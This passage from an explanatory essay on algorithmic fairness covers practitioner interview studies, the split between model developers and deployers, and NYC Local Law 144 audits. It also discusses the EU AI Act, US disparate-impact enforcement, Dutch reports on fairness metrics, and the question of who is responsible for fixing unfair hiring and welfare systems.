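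The reward system is better evidence that organizations steer teams toward working on the model. People told Rakova and colleagues that their employers rewarded complex technical solutions whether or not a problem needed one, and gave qualitative work low priority because engineering teams lacked the skills for it. An engineer who spends three months on a new training penalty has a paper or presentation to show for it, while someone who spends three months persuading a hospital to offer patients a second appointment may have nothing similar to show.

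Changes outside the model often need authority that engineers lack. One engineer can usually reweight the data, but removing a label from a captioning product takes a product manager, and making the consequences of a flag less severe in Amsterdam would have run into national welfare law. The practitioners in Balayn and colleagues' study often said they could point out a harm, but that whoever had ordered the model decided whether to use it. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) found that practitioners tried to get around this by taking on "bridging" work beyond their job descriptions, explaining fairness to colleagues in other roles and trying to agree with them on what to test.

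Such arrangements are fragile. Several of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed had left their organisations by October 2020. Rumman Chowdhury, who co-wrote the paper, went on to lead Twitter's machine learning ethics team, which worked on the cropping study. Twitter laid off nearly all of that team in November 2022, soon after Elon Musk bought the company. The preview and the uncropped photos were already part of the product by then, so that fix didn't depend on the team's survival, as it would have if someone had needed to check the error rates every month.

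These interviews took place in 2022 or earlier, mostly with people who cared enough about ethics to work on it. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements. Managers who rejected a recommendation for good reasons, for example because it would have made the service worse for everyone, barely appear in either study.

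### When one company trains the model and another uses it

Consultants in the 2020 workshops didn't know how to check data that belonged to a client, or how to monitor a system after delivering it. General-purpose language models have made this split between companies much more common, because one company trains a model and thousands of others build products on it.

| What might need to change | Company that trains the model | Company that uses it |
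|---|---|---|
| Training data and post-training | Controls them | Usually can't see or change them |
| Instructions and filters | Sets the defaults | Adds its own |
| Information people must supply | Little control | Decides |
| What happens after an output | Can set limits in a contract | Decides |
| Results for the people affected | Rarely sees them | Could record them |

In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, models that looked fair with plain prompts showed gaps between groups once the prompts resembled a real employer's. A developer may never see the employer's prompt, and the employer can't edit the model, so each can act reasonably and still blame the other for the gaps.

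The developer is likely to work on the model because that is the part it controls and one improvement reaches every customer. This division of labour is sensible, but it fails if customers take the developer's test results as evidence about their own product and do no testing themselves. Few developers can follow what happens to a rejected applicant, so only the employer could find out.

Contracts could help. One practitioner told Rakova and colleagues that their team might do better to refuse customers who wouldn't agree to assess a system in use. That is easier for a company with many customers, and a rival may accept the ones it turns away.

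Courts are also starting to decide who is legally responsible for the outcomes. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant's discrimination case against Workday, a hiring software vendor, go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers using its software. If that theory succeeds, a vendor could be liable for the outcomes of its customers' hiring, and would have a reason to care about those as well as the results on its own test set.

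### What the law asks companies to measure

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is a clear example of a legal duty based on a fairness metric. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen people for jobs or promotions must have an independent auditor examine the tool every year and must publish a summary of the audit.

The auditor calculates the share of each sex and racial group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group. If the tool selects 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish this ratio but not to act on it, although other discrimination laws might require action. The audit doesn't have to cover age, disability or what happens at the interview.

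The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool alone, giving it more weight than any other factor, or letting it overrule other conclusions. An employer can therefore decide that its managers' opinions carry more weight than the tool and that it doesn't need an audit. The evidence on human oversight suggests that involving managers could make hiring fairer or less fair, but the law wouldn't require anyone to check which had happened.

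For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators looked up 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them. The rest may have broken the law, used no such tool, or decided that their tool fell outside the law's definition, and an outsider can't tell which. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

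The European Union's AI Act covers more of the system but gives less guidance on measurement. For "high-risk" uses such as hiring and welfare, the supplier must look for bias in the system's data and try to prevent it, according to *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site. The supplier must also manage risks throughout the system's life and design it so that people can oversee it. An organisation that uses the system must assign that oversight to competent staff, and public bodies must assess the effect on people's rights before they start using it. The Act doesn't specify which fairness metric to use or how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

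That seems much closer to what the interviewed practitioners wanted. But the risk management duty covers only risks the supplier can reduce through the system's design and development, or by giving users adequate technical information. It doesn't cover a welfare office that punishes honest mistakes too harshly. The duties for high-risk uses were originally due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

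In the United States, by contrast, President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give low priority to enforcing the rules on disparate impact, the legal term for when a practice looks neutral but disadvantages a group. People can still sue employers over it, because Congress wrote this liability into employment law in 1991. But someone has to suspect a problem and be able to afford to prove it, and rejected applicants seldom know how many others were rejected.

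This retreat from enforcement removes a reason both to debias models and to redesign hiring, because a disparate-impact case can force an employer to replace a whole hiring practice, not only to adjust a model. The 1991 law discourages one kind of debiasing by forbidding employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests for different races or sexes. An employer worried about unequal results has a legal reason to look at what the test measures and whether the job requires it. So the law keeps teams working on the model in some cases and pushes them away from it in others.

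### Can a fairness metric show discrimination?

The Dutch public body that hears discrimination complaints wanted to know whether fairness methods matched the legal test. In a January 2026 report on the question, Weerts, a computer scientist at Eindhoven, concluded that the methods overlap with the law but can't by themselves prove or prevent discrimination.

In Cursor's hiring example, a metric can show how many more men than women an algorithm selects, but not whether the employer has a justified reason, which applicants to compare, or how rejection harms the women.

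The choice of whom to compare can determine whether there is a gap in selection rates. Suppose 80 men and 20 women apply to an engineering firm, which selects eight men and one woman, or 10% of the men and 5% of the women. If only 40 of the men and five of the women have the licence that the firm requires, it has selected 20% of each qualified group, and the gap disappears. But that comparison is valid only if the licence is a fair requirement. A court would want to know whether the work needs it, which can't be calculated from the applicants' data.

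Weerts also criticises methods that optimise a model subject to a condition, such as equal selection of men and women. Weerts says there are "a billion ways to achieve that", and many have nothing to do with why anyone wanted equality. Suppose an employer's model selects too few women because it marks down career breaks. The employer could equalise the numbers by selecting women who narrowly missed the cut-off, most of whom never took a break. This would meet the condition, but a woman marked down for spending two years caring for a parent would be no better off.

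*Samenvatting en handvatten fairness methodes* (2026), a summary by the Dutch human rights institute (College voor de Rechten van de Mens), still gives fairness methods a role in testing for discrimination. It tells organisations to combine them with continued monitoring and expertise from several disciplines, and to make testing part of their normal work. Nearly 30 Dutch organisations have also agreed on a non-binding guideline for profiling algorithms.

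Cursor asked Weerts whether the government should stop using algorithms to look for fraud, as Amnesty International has suggested. Weerts found the question difficult but, as an engineer, thought it should be possible to do it properly in some cases. Doing so means paying for experts and upkeep for years, and Weerts thought the money might do more good if spent on preventing fraud. Deciding which should take priority would require figures for both options. The report analyses methods and law, so it doesn't show how often organisations with good metrics go on to discriminate.

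A Dutch state commission argues in *Voortgangsrapportage principes voor profilering* (2026) that the law does too little to limit profiling by public bodies, which often present it as a technical choice. There is then no explicit democratic decision about whether the public wants profiling at all. Something similar may have happened in Amsterdam, where councillors heard about Smart Check late.

### If the whole system is at fault, who has to fix it?

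A serious objection to focusing on the wider system is that it can leave nobody clearly responsible for fixing the unfairness. Engineers can blame the policy, managers can blame the software, and ministers can promise a review. A high error rate is easier to act on, because a company can tell an engineer to lower it and an auditor can check the result. A company that dislikes outside scrutiny may also find it convenient to say that fairness is too complex for any single number to measure.

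The interviews give this objection some support. Balayn and colleagues asked practitioners who was responsible for dealing with harm. Some said developers, because nobody above them could read the code. Others said senior managers, an ethics committee, or the client who had ordered the model. Very few worked somewhere that had clearly assigned the job. When responsibility is this unclear, defining the problem more broadly could easily mean that less gets done.

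But a metric is easy to check only if someone has access to the data and the power to look. Local Law 144 has a simple metric, but outsiders still can't tell who is complying. A team can also meet its chosen metric while another gap widens unnoticed, as happened with parents in Amsterdam.

Duties can also attach to procedures and results, as they have with accessibility for disabled users. A participant in the checklist workshops recalled that teams at their company used to release products with known accessibility faults, but that later a fault on the accessibility list would stop a release, even if only one person had asked for the check. According to Madaio and colleagues, this clarity protected the person who spoke up. Accessibility is easier to specify than fairness, since a screen reader either reads a button aloud or doesn't. The precedent is therefore better evidence that a company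 can enforce a fairness duty than that it would know what to write in one.

For a welfare office, a duty about procedure might require one named official to answer every appeal within four weeks. A duty about results might require the office to publish how many investigations of each group found nothing wrong. An outsider could check compliance with either duty at least as easily as an error rate on a private test set. The duty about results would also let the office choose the most effective way to reduce the number of such investigations, such as retraining its model, raising its threshold for investigating or replacing visits with phone calls.

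Such duties can fail too. An office could improve its published figures by counting a missing signature as wrongdoing, and an official can meet every appeal deadline by refusing all the appeals. Results for small groups take years to accumulate. An independent reviewer would have to inspect a sample of cases, which costs more than rerunning a calculation.

Someone also needs the power to stop an AI system. Rakova and colleagues discussed their findings with 13 groups at a machine learning conference, and several groups wanted people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, to be able to veto a system. The participants were already interested in responsible AI, and nobody has compared companies with and without such a veto. A veto held by many people could block a useful product as easily as a harmful one, so a company might limit it to serious harms and require a written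 reason.

Who the law holds responsible can matter as much as what it requires. If only the vendor of a hiring model has to report a metric, an employer can put the report away and keep hiring as before. An employer that has to answer for its own hiring results has a reason to demand the vendor's test data, try the model on its own applicants, and check how its managers use the scores.
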